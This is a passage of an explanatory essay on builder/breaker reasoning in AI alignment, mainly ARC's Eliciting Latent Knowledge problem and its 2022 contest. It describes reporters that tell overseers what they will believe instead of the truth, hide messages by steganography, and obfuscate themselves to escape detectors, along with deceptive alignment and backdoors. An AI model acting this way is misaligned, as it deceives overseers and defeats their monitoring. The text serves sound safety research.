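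The builder has promised a competitive solution, so the money for assistants may run out before people learn everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce. Its answers are correct on everything these people can check, but wrong when tampering relies on something they never learned.

The builder can defeat the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, using a similar amount of computation. Without such an argument, the builder can suggest one experiment after another that might reveal the missing fact, and the breaker can keep answering that none of them would. This gives the breaker a good deal of freedom, because the builder then wins only by showing that these answers contradict each other.

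The builder next proposes using gradient descent to improve the human Bayes net, which is people's own model of the world. In this proposal, called imitative generalization, a computer searches through possible changes to the net, estimates how well people would predict the footage if they adopted each one, and keeps the change that helps most, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People then use the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions. If this works, they get the best net possible within the computing budget, and science no longer limits them.

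The breaker asks what the improved net contains. The builder hopes that it adds something about transistors and leaves the nodes for diamonds and thieves unchanged, but the net that predicts best may not have any such nodes. People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but have no idea how to answer a question about the diamond. A net that kept a node labelled "diamond" but changed what the node stood for would be at least as bad, especially if nobody noticed.

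Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think in terms of solid objects, or predict society from large-scale patterns without representing individual people. The researchers worry most about messier mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither simpler nor more detailed versions of human ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets this difficulty aside by assuming that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables.

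The problem may be solvable despite a mismatch. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens give us the program that runs our universe and a way to watch ourselves inside it. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program in front of us, we might work out fairly quickly which parts correspond to everyday things. The difficulty is describing how we would recognise the right correspondence for any model we might receive. If nobody can describe this, the developers can only train a reporter on the cases they can label, and they may get a human simulator again.

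### Penalising the human simulator

When a proposal relies on better data, the breaker's standard response is now to imagine a reporter that simulates whoever produced the data. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more general tactic called "get what you train for". The breaker assumes the model gives whatever answers score best in training, then checks whether those answers have to be honest. ARC suspects that a solution will have to consider how the reporter works internally as well as what it says.

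One way to do this is regularisation, in which developers add a penalty for some feature of the reporter, such as its size, to the score that training minimises. If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should produce the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a feature whose penalty is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

Penalising complexity looks promising, because the direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, and the penalty would then favour it. The human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, including how everything in it is related. The direct translator only needs something like a dictionary that gives the meaning of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

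The breaker answers by making the predictor's net bigger. The human simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on the human net, but the dictionary may get longer. If the predictor describes a room in terms of solid objects, a definition of "person" can be fairly short. The definition will be longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. At some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the dictionary, and the penalty pushes training towards it.

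Christiano and colleagues check this argument in the Game of Life, a world where they can state everything precisely. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally and one that flickers.

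To answer a question about an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues expect to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator can be more complex than the human simulator. It can also need more computing time, because it has to check every cell in a pattern.

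A cleverer penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes its prediction of the footage last, so a reporter that needs this prediction before it can answer is suspicious. The builder lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's intermediate results to read, and penalises it for all the computation that produced them. The builder also has to penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest results and redo the rest of the predictor's work itself.

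Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a false screen, which later rips in full view of the camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out that the screen rips, because that is how people will learn of the theft. The simulator therefore uses more computation and gets a larger penalty.

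The breaker looks for a case where the order is reversed and the predictor can predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. A very competent thief might tamper with the camera first, then take the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the camera shows a false picture, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it.

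A bad reporter can exploit this by saying that the diamond is safe as soon as it has good reason to think either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. An honest reporter has to keep computing until it knows whether the diamond itself will be safe. If the shortcut ever saves computation in training without causing a wrong answer, training may select for it, and the reporter will then give the wrong answer about the competent thief. This reporter is partly honest, unlike the original human simulator, and the builder might have missed it if they had tested the penalty only against the simulator.

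Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. The report leaves open the possibility that a penalty on computing time alone might work, if someone could design training questions hard enough for the human simulator. Another strategy compares the reporter's answers across many situations. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

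Each successful counterexample adds something to the test case. The Alignment Research Center lists nine features that have built up this way. A new strategy has to work in a world that has all of them, unless the builder can show that some are impossible or contradict each other. For example, one counterexample requires the predictor's net to be enormous, and another requires it to have a very short description. A net based on physics could meet both requirements despite their apparent conflict, because a few simple physical laws can govern a huge number of atoms.

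### Simple test cases and vague steps

The test case can use a predictor that reasons with one big Bayes net, even though nobody expects a real AI to work that way, because the builder is looking for a strategy that works whatever goes on inside the predictor. A real trained model probably uses a mixture of shortcuts, different methods for different situations, and techniques that nobody has thought of. But a predictor that used a Bayes net would be logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy that fails on it doesn't meet the builder's standard, however unlikely such a predictor is.

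Christiano and colleagues also expect the simple case to be informative about realistic ones. A messy model would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net, among other things, so a solution would have to handle it anyway. They find it hard to see why a strategy that works on a messy predictor would fail on a tidy one, where it is fairly clear what an honest reporter would do. Messiness might delay a method's failure, though. In their hypothetical example, a method that fails once a Bayes net has a billion parameters might work until a messy model has a trillion, because most of the messy model's parameters wouldn't belong to a single net.

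The builder can't defeat a counterexample just by calling it unrealistic, but can object to a particular simplification. For example, the ELK report treats human learning as adopting a new Bayes net. A builder who thinks this leaves out something important can say what it is and demand a test case that includes it.

Success in a simple case also proves much less than failure does. A strategy that worked for Bayes nets would still have to work for other kinds of predictor, such as one that makes logical deductions from premises supplied by a neural network. After that, it would probably need to be tested in experiments.

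The players can leave out details that they could fill in on request. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician writing an informal proof that could be made formal. For example, they say very little about how the AI assistants would work, because the breaker's argument about the cost of science applies to any version of them. If the breaker could defeat only some versions, the builder would have to choose one and describe it. The breaker must also be able to fill in the details of a counterexample, and one that nobody can make precise is a sign that its author has relied too much on intuition.

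The Alignment Research Center gave contestants similar advice. They could submit a broad idea if they also supplied a counterexample to every version of it. Otherwise they had to describe at least one version precisely enough for someone to implement it. The Center also told anyone proposing a new penalty to have in mind a concrete case with all nine features, and to check that the penalty favoured the direct translator in that case.

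## Deciding which failure stories count

When a breaker tells a strange failure story, the builder may reply that it would never happen. The players then need a standard for which stories are plausible. It must exclude enough stories that some plan can survive, but include some that the players don't expect to happen, because otherwise it gives no protection against surprises.

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He gave this standard in the comments on *My research methodology*, when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, asked him when a story is compelling enough to make him go back to looking for an algorithm.

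Shah's example was an objection, raised around 2016, that iterated amplification would have trouble translating between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano kept working on the method, and Shah thought the objection that later persuaded Christiano was mostly a clearer and more general version of the same one. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification could fail. Until mid-2017 he thought it might still work without many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed a fundamentally new ingredient. He added that no clean line separates a big change to an algorithm from a new algorithm. A plausible failure story is therefore enough to reject the current version of a plan, but not to decide whether to repair the plan or drop it.

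Shah also pointed out that with such a low bar, a breaker could tell much the same story about every plan. In that story, the model learns a rule that works in all the situations its developers considered, but the rule misfires in a situation they didn't consider and causes a disaster. This story is consistent with everything known about the world.

Christiano accepts that as a starting point, but he wants the breaker to explain what the rule is and why following it would lead the model to kill people. He usually begins by describing the model that training produced, which has to behave well on the training data and terribly somewhere else. Then he tries to refute the story, perhaps by finding another model that does better in training or that training would reach more easily.

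Christiano can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so at some point he stops adding details to a failure story and judges whether someone could fill in the rest. Theorists who study algorithms on graphs, which are networks of points and links, have an easier time. A theorist might begin with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters joined by only two links, but could list every point and link if anyone doubted it. Nobody can do that for a story about the world, and Christiano concedes that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded. Shah concluded that the method takes a fair amount of intuition and that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's. This is a weakness because two competent breakers could disagree about whether a plan has failed.

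Christiano rejects failure stories that work only because the model is too weak, for example because it can't speak ordinary language or understand roughly what people want.

A failure story can pass without being a prediction. Demski's example in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is "wireheading", in which an AI trained with rewards takes control of the reward signal itself. A breaker who brings up wireheading is claiming only that the training doesn't rule it out, though Demski can see why a newcomer might think alignment researchers are confident it will happen. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

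### Five standards for a plan

A commenter on Christiano's post listed five standards that researchers might apply, from the most lenient to the strictest:

1. **Naive alignment.** Someone can tell a story about how the plan works. The commenter expected many AI labs to stop here.
2. **Typical-case alignment.** Researchers have tried hard to think of ways the plan could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this from the better labs, with large and respected safety teams.
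3. **Worst-case alignment.** Researchers have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure. The commenter took this to be Christiano's standard.
4. **Ordinary paranoia.** They can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset.** They can also write out an argument that the plan won't fail, using fairly concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and contain no value-laden concepts. The commenter thought MIRI favoured this standard.

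If a breaker tells a coherent failure story that has a 5% chance of coming true, the plan can still pass the typical-case standard but would probably fail the worst-case one. The commenter noticed that Christiano's standard depends heavily on how strictly "plausible" is read. A strict reading makes the standard look like typical-case alignment, and a loose one makes it look like ordinary paranoia.

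Christiano replied that he doesn't see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, or think a firm line between them is needed. As the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure story should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously absurd. He sees the fifth standard as a more distant stopping point. Once researchers have failed for a while to find a failure story, they can ask why and try to write an argument that there can't be one. He also expects experiments to take over more of the work as a plan nears that point.

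The names of the last two standards come from Yudkowsky's dialogues, but the commenter's "ordinary paranoia" is much more demanding than Yudkowsky's, which only involves guarding against the attacks one imagines. The reference entry *security mindset* adds that building a tight argument for a system's security takes a different mindset from finding holes in it. A team that is very good at finding holes might therefore meet the fourth standard but be unable to meet the fifth.

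### Checking a story about simulated physics

Christiano gives an example of a story that failed its first check. The story is about imitative generalization, the strategy of searching for a better description of the world for people to adopt.

In the story, the AI models the world as atoms and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. To predict its own training data, it reads the bits off the simulated computer that stores them. It never learns anything explicit about how atoms relate to people, cameras or anything else that humans talk about.

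People who want to predict the footage equally well need all the same facts about atoms. Call these facts L. They would also like to have some further facts, H, about which arrangements of atoms amount to a hacked camera. The search judges a description by how believable it is and how well it predicts the data. Adding H doesn't improve the predictions, because L is already enough to work out the footage. Nor can it make the description more believable, because two claims together are never more probable than one of them alone:

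P(L and H) ≤ P(L)

Therefore, nothing pushes the search to include H. People get excellent predictions but can't tell whether the footage is real.

After a little inspection, Christiano ruled out the story as he had told it because it was inconsistent. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate. Since a computer needs many atoms to store the position of one, it can't track every atom in a world that includes itself.

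But the failure didn't depend on simulating everything. An AI that can't track every atom has to use shortcuts for some parts of the world. These can still be more detailed than human concepts, though Christiano thinks it more realistic that they would be simpler but alien. Either way, facts that connect the AI's concepts to human ones may not improve its predictions, so the search may still leave them out. He thinks this version could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the strategy. A builder who finds a contradiction in a story should therefore check whether the breaker can remove the contradictory detail and keep the failure.

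Christiano included this example partly to show how loosely he is willing to interpret "plausible". He finds it extremely difficult to make a story both completely concrete and realistic, so he expects stories to sound stranger as he adds detail.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

The right answer to the objection "that's far-fetched" depends on why the breaker is assuming the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes several reasons for doing this that he thinks researchers often confuse. The table gives four of these reasons and the answer he recommends for each.

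| Reason for assuming the worst | Example | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | A misaligned AI looks for a harmful action that ten clever reviewers will miss | It would be a strange action, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. You need to show that there is no such search, or that it couldn't find a harmful action. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the models that training could produce are misaligned | I disagree. Things probably are about this bad, and we should argue about how common the bad outcomes are. |
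| Your work matters more in worse worlds | Someone who expects alignment to go well works on the case where it is hard | I agree that this is worse than we should expect, but it is where I can make the biggest difference. |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data and corrupts it | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing, along with the other unlikely failures. |

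Shlegeris also mentions that solutions to the worst case tend to work in easier cases, and credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that people's plans are usually too optimistic. Mary Phuong suggested to him that when to believe things will go badly is a separate question from when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. People who confuse the two may argue about the probability of a scenario that the breaker already agrees is unlikely.

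If an AI is optimizing against its developers, the rarity of harmful actions gives them little protection, because the AI is searching for exceptions and a single one is enough to defeat them. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates how a rare exception can turn up, using the puzzle of finding the smallest number above 1 that contains only the digits 0 and 1 in every base from 2 up to some limit. The answer is 4 if the limit is base 4, but 82,000 if the limit is base 5. When Garrabrant wrote the post, nobody knew whether any number worked for bases 2 to 6. A scientist might estimate how rare such numbers should be and say that there clearly isn't one, but a mathematician would call the question open. Developers facing such an AI should think like the mathematician.

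### Searching for gaps and training a model

Shlegeris wrote his post soon after noticing that he had been confusing two of these reasons himself. A misaligned AI will look for gaps in its developers' defences, but gradient descent only adjusts a model to do better in training, not to make it dangerous.

Suppose a misaligned AI could use any of a thousand tricks to get through training without being caught. Developers who block 999 of them have achieved very little if the AI can find the last one. Suppose instead that training is equally likely to produce any of the possible models, and that one in a thousand of these is misaligned and able to hide it. The chance of getting such a model is then 0.1%. Making these models half as common halves the risk, even though many remain possible, because only a model that training actually produces can do harm.

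One failure story in ELK is that training could produce a human simulator. By Shlegeris's reasoning, developers deciding whether to use a strategy would want to know how likely that outcome is, but Christiano lets the breaker win by showing only that it is possible. His counterexamples are good reasons to keep looking for a strategy that works in every case, but weaker evidence that a particular training run would go wrong.

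The rarity of bad models is less reassuring if they score better in training. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Gradient descent selects for high scores, so when predictable labeling mistakes let a human simulator outscore an honest reporter, training may find the simulator even if simulators are only a tiny share of the possible reporters.

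It is also easy to count the wrong possibilities. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that there are more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of other goals, than to robust alignment. A commenter on Christiano's post made a similar argument about bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Gradient descent doesn't choose models at random either. Another commenter replied that the comparison assumes somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

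Developers would therefore need an estimate of how often a model will behave badly in practice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build a tool that estimates how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The tool would have to withstand adversarial pressure, because training might otherwise lower the estimate by exploiting the tool's mistakes and leave the model as dangerous as before.

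### Putting numbers on failure stories

Demski thinks the builder and breaker can play the game with probabilities too. The builder then argues for a probabilistic conclusion, such as a limit on the chance of catastrophe. A builder who thinks a counterexample is too unlikely to matter has to state assumptions that make it unlikely.

In one of Demski's examples, the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of all tails is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which may well be too high if the result would be catastrophic. With thirty coins it is about one in a billion, and with the billions of coins that Demski imagines, the builder can safely ignore it.

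These figures depend on the coins being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they all came from a faulty batch of two-tailed coins. Ten coins will then all land tails about 1.1% of the time, and adding more coins cannot bring the chance below 1%.

Developers face the same problem with defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or share the same failures. Ten safeguards that each fail half the time are like the ten coins. A breaker who can describe one cause that would defeat them all has a much stronger objection than one who finds a separate weakness in each.

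Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to corrupt the training data, but he guesses that there are about a hundred other scenarios that are just as plausible. He doesn't give probabilities. If there were a hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a hundred failure stories each had a 0.1% chance of happening, the total would be about 10%. Demski similarly argues that a breaker's single counterexample may be improbable, but if the breaker could obviously describe many more like it, they may be "collectively too probable to dismiss".

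If a shared cause means the hundred failures would all happen together or not at all, the chance of trouble is only 1%. Shared causes raise the risk when a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, and lower it when any one of many failures would be enough.

Numbers also matter to Shlegeris's argument about where work makes the most difference. He supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Let x be the amount of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem, in suitable units. The chance of success P and the slope of the curve are:

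P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

slope = P × (1 − P)

The slope is 0.25 if the chance of doom is 50%, and 0.0099 if it is 1% or 99%. A small amount of progress therefore changes that chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

Yudkowsky uses the same idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A fictional start-up is building drones that buy and sell goods, and its leader isn't worried about security. A security expert puts the odds against the start-up's success at 1,000,000 to 1. She thinks a few tips, given very tactfully, might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That fivefold improvement only raises the chance of success from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

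Researchers therefore have a reason to work on worlds that are worse than expected if they think doom is unlikely, and on better ones if they think it is likely. They also have to consider how probable those worlds are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 1% risk of doom, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. A small amount of progress is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 in the hard world and 0.9 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.009 in the easy one, so the researcher should still concentrate on the hard world. The easy world would be the better choice if the hard one were less than about 4% likely.

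A commenter on Shlegeris's post added that other researchers' choices also matter. If everyone else is working on worlds with even odds of doom, a newcomer might do more good by working on a neglected world where doom is 90% likely. These arguments about how to spend research time can justify studying an unlikely failure story, but they don't make the story more likely to come true.

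## Finding objections that defeat whole families of plans

A breaker with several plausible objections should usually start with the one that defeats the most plans. If only one of 1,024 candidate plans works, finding it takes ten objections when each removes half of the remaining plans, but may take 1,023 when each removes a single plan.

Demski gives similar advice in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, where a good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. To find one, the breaker has to work out what the proposals have in common. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a learner looks for the right answer by collecting counterexamples to wrong ones.

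### Learning from counterexamples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyses a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by making guesses. In what Angluin calls an equivalence query, the learner proposes a set and a teacher says whether it is the right one. If it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample, which is an item that is in only one of the two sets. For example, a learner trying to work out which poker hands beat which might guess that a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reply with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

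Now suppose the unknown set contains just one string of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 such strings, and the learner guesses a wrong one. The teacher can reply with the guessed string, which isn't in the set, or the correct string, which is. An unhelpful teacher always returns the guessed string, so the learner eliminates one possibility at a time and may need 1,023 guesses. A helpful teacher ends the search immediately by giving the correct string.

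The learner can overcome an unhelpful teacher if it may guess sets that aren't on the list of candidates. In Angluin's majority-vote strategy, the learner guesses the set of all items that belong to more than half of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample the teacher picks rules out at least half of those candidates, so 1,024 candidates take at most ten guesses. The binary strings take only one. Each string belongs to just one of the 1,024 candidate sets, so the majority guess is the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the correct string.

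A builder may be able to do something similar by proposing a version of a plan that shares many features with the alternatives, so that an objection to it will probably count against them too. But the majority-vote strategy needs a list of all the candidates, which Angluin says is impractical in most domains. Nobody has such a list for alignment plans, or knows whether it would include a plan that works.

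If the plans share no flaw, a breaker may have no quick way to show that they all fail. Suppose the last example had the empty set as an extra candidate, and it was the right answer. Even a perfectly helpful teacher would then have to rule out the 1,024 original candidates one by one, because no example counts against more than one of them.

Engineers use a similar process, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs automatically. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a verifier looks for an input that makes the program fail. If the verifier finds one, the synthesizer proposes another program that handles all the inputs found so far, and the process repeats. This always produces a correct program if there are finitely many candidates and at least one is correct, but with infinitely many candidates it may go on forever, as builder and breaker might.

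In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether better-chosen counterexamples would let this process solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They began with a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample, since programmers find bugs more easily from simple failures. They proved that this doesn't change which problems the process can solve. A synthesizer that receives arbitrary counterexamples can find the smallest one itself, by restricting its program to one input at a time and submitting each version until the verifier returns a counterexample.

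They also considered a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the synthesizer has already seen. This makes some problems solvable and others unsolvable. Suppose the synthesizer is trying to identify all the whole numbers below some limit. If it guesses a limit that is too high, every counterexample is larger than every correct example, so the verifier can't return any and the synthesizer never corrects its guess.

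The newly solvable problems are those in which the synthesizer has limited memory and can use the verifier to recover forgotten examples. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, showed that with unlimited memory, the restriction makes some problems unsolvable without making any others solvable.

The 2014 theorems address whether the process eventually succeeds. Jha and Seshia left open whether using the smallest counterexamples would make it succeed in fewer rounds, which matters more to researchers with limited time. The binary strings example shows that the choice of counterexample can make an enormous difference to speed.

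Finding the fewest objections that together defeat every bad plan can be very hard. Jha and Seshia proved that reaching the right answer with the fewest queries is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as many problems with no known efficient general solution. Their proof uses the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, which is the same problem a breaker faces when choosing objections.

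A breaker who always picks the objection that defeats the most plans may use more objections than necessary. Suppose there are six bad plans. One objection defeats plans 1, 2 and 3, another defeats 4, 5 and 6, and a third defeats 2, 3, 4 and 5. A breaker who starts with the third objection will still need the other two, which would have been enough on their own. The broadest objection is a sensible place to start, but the breaker should also look at which plans it doesn't defeat.

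### The ELK contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for ELK training strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample ARC had already described, so that a breaker would need to add something new to the test case. If several people submitted a similar idea during the contest, ARC might post a counterexample to it, which later entrants also had to handle. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break, but the largest prize it awarded was $20,000.

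The organisers were surprised by the number, quality and similarity of the submissions. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. About 90% of them fitted into fewer than twenty families, which the organisers arranged by which counterexamples applied.

This convergence among proposals makes general objections more valuable, since a breaker can use one objection to answer many proposals. It is weaker evidence that researchers have covered most of the possible strategies. The entrants may have had similar ideas partly because ARC had directed them to the same report, with the same examples and advice about what looked promising.

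The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, received by the first-round cut-off of January 14, and awarded $70,000 for them. The organisers admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. They were sure they had made mistakes, but didn't have time to correct them. They also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

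### Reporters that are useful to another AI

A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answers also depend on what happened off camera. Several proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers vary more.

The breaker replies with a reporter whose answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the footage, then describes that world.

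The builder can repair the proposal by rewarding useful variation. A second AI receives the reporter's answers and tries to use them for a task, such as working out the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. Random-looking answers might not help much if the second AI has limited computing power.

But the reporter can help the second AI by hiding messages in its answers, a practice known as steganography. If it can word each answer in two ways without changing the meaning, a thousand answers can carry a thousand bits of hidden information. When people don't know the answer to a question, it can also say yes or no according to a code. The Alignment Research Center thought a reporter would essentially always have such channels, so it gave proposals with this weakness only honorable mentions.

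Some entrants blocked these channels by removing differences in wording, or by allowing only a few possible answers to each question, and by requiring all the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter then can't make up each answer separately.

The reporter may still be able to hide a message in which complete, consistent story it tells. The footage doesn't determine what is happening on the far side of the moon, so the reporter could use its description of events there as a code. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but some relevant questions have the same problem. If tampering is possible, many events could explain the same footage, and the reporter can choose whichever explanation carries the most information. It might even use its answer about whether tampering occurred as part of the code.

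ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general, and its objection worked only if efficient encoding was possible. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it. The builder had made some progress because the objection now depended on a more specific claim about the world.

### Continuous reporters

Sam Marks proposed a reporter whose answers change only a little when the world changes only a little. A thief might block the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, and goes up entirely between two frames of the video.

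The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. A human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts and then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe. The builder can penalise sudden changes like this. The builder measures how much the predictor's internal state has changed, because nobody can directly measure how much the world has changed.

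The breaker describes a predictor for which this measurement is misleading. The predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, so inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but may greatly change what that state represents. An honest reporter's answers will then change sharply after small changes in the predictor's state, and the penalty may favour a human simulator.

The builder could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example so that small changes in its internal state lead to small changes in the footage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that such a representation always exists. Small differences in the world can also lead to large ones, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum abruptly changes where it is a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that made the direct translator reliably smoother than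 the human simulator, but it didn't rule one out.

### Reporters limited to few activations

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A human simulator needs the activations that encode the footage, while a direct translator needs earlier ones that encode what happened. Several entrants therefore tried to limit which of the predictor's activations the reporter could use.

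If the reporter is allowed to choose activations separately for each question, the breaker can reuse the competent thief example from the original ELK report, in which the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. A dishonest answer may then need fewer activations than an honest one.

To prevent this, the builder can assign a small, fixed set of activations to each question. But a predictor might store facts in whatever order it infers them, so the fact about the diamond would be in a different place each time. No small, fixed set would then be enough for an honest answer. The builder has to let the reporter search for the fact, and the competent thief becomes a problem again.

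Another repair is to train many reporters, each with a different random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets will be enough to translate but not enough to simulate people. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every subset that is enough for translation will also be enough for simulation.

These proposals were also hard to judge. In one version, the builder penalises the reporter if another model can reconstruct the footage from the activations the reporter used. The Alignment Research Center found that the counterexample to this had the same structure as the competent thief but was technically different, and wasn't sure whether the proposal deserved a prize. When anyone who forces a new counterexample wins a prize, the result may depend on how broadly the breaker has described the old ones.

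### The obfuscated human simulator

A single objection defeated a group of proposals that looked for signs of human simulation inside the reporter. A human simulator has to contain some model of how people think, so the builder hopes to detect that model and penalise any reporter that has it. The entrants suggested at least three ways to do this:

- Train another AI to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if this works.
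- Measure how much someone would have to alter the reporter to turn it into a good predictor of people.
- Compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people.

The breaker replies that training could produce an obfuscated human simulator. An obfuscated program has been rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can easily understand it or reuse its parts. An obfuscated simulator doesn't help anyone predict people, because unscrambling it could take more work than learning to predict people from scratch.

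Obfuscation makes the simulator larger and slower, but it may still be smaller and faster than the direct translator. If the complexity penalty is 10 for an ordinary simulator, 20 for an obfuscated one and 100 for the translator, training will favour the obfuscated simulator over the translator. The builder's detector makes an obfuscated simulator more likely, because it penalises only the simulators it can recognise.

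The same objection defeats a repair to one of the strategies in the original ELK report. That strategy penalised a reporter if it also worked with many other predictors, because a human simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor can supply. The breaker described a simulator that checks which predictor it has and gives inconsistent answers if it has the wrong one. Two entrants then suggested penalising reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. An obfuscated simulator is hard to adapt, so it avoids this penalty too.

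The Alignment Research Center points out that strong forms of obfuscation are widely considered possible, but that simpler forms would be enough for the objection to work against each of these proposals. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related result about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. Defending against them is exactly as hard as learning if computing power is unlimited. With limited computing power, defense is easier than learning, but impossible for classes of programs rich enough to support obfuscation. An attacker inserts these backdoors, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce an obfuscated simulator.

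All of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. If a builder could show that this is false, the counterexamples would all fail at once, and critics would need a new objection to the proposals.

The breaker adapted the human simulator to several other families in much the same way:

| Proposal | Why it might work | The human simulator that survives it |
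|---|---|---|
| Hide random parts of the footage | The simulator may not see the clue that would tell people the truth | It gives the best guess about people's answers from what it can see |
| Train on answers from more and more careful judges | The reporter may extrapolate to the truth | It imitates a judge more careful than any in training, who still misses some tampering |
| Reward answers that help people predict later footage | True answers should help people predict | It works out the later footage first, then gives the answer people would give after seeing it |
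| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters should agree with each other | Training favours simulators, so they are the ones that agree |

### A general objection to feedback

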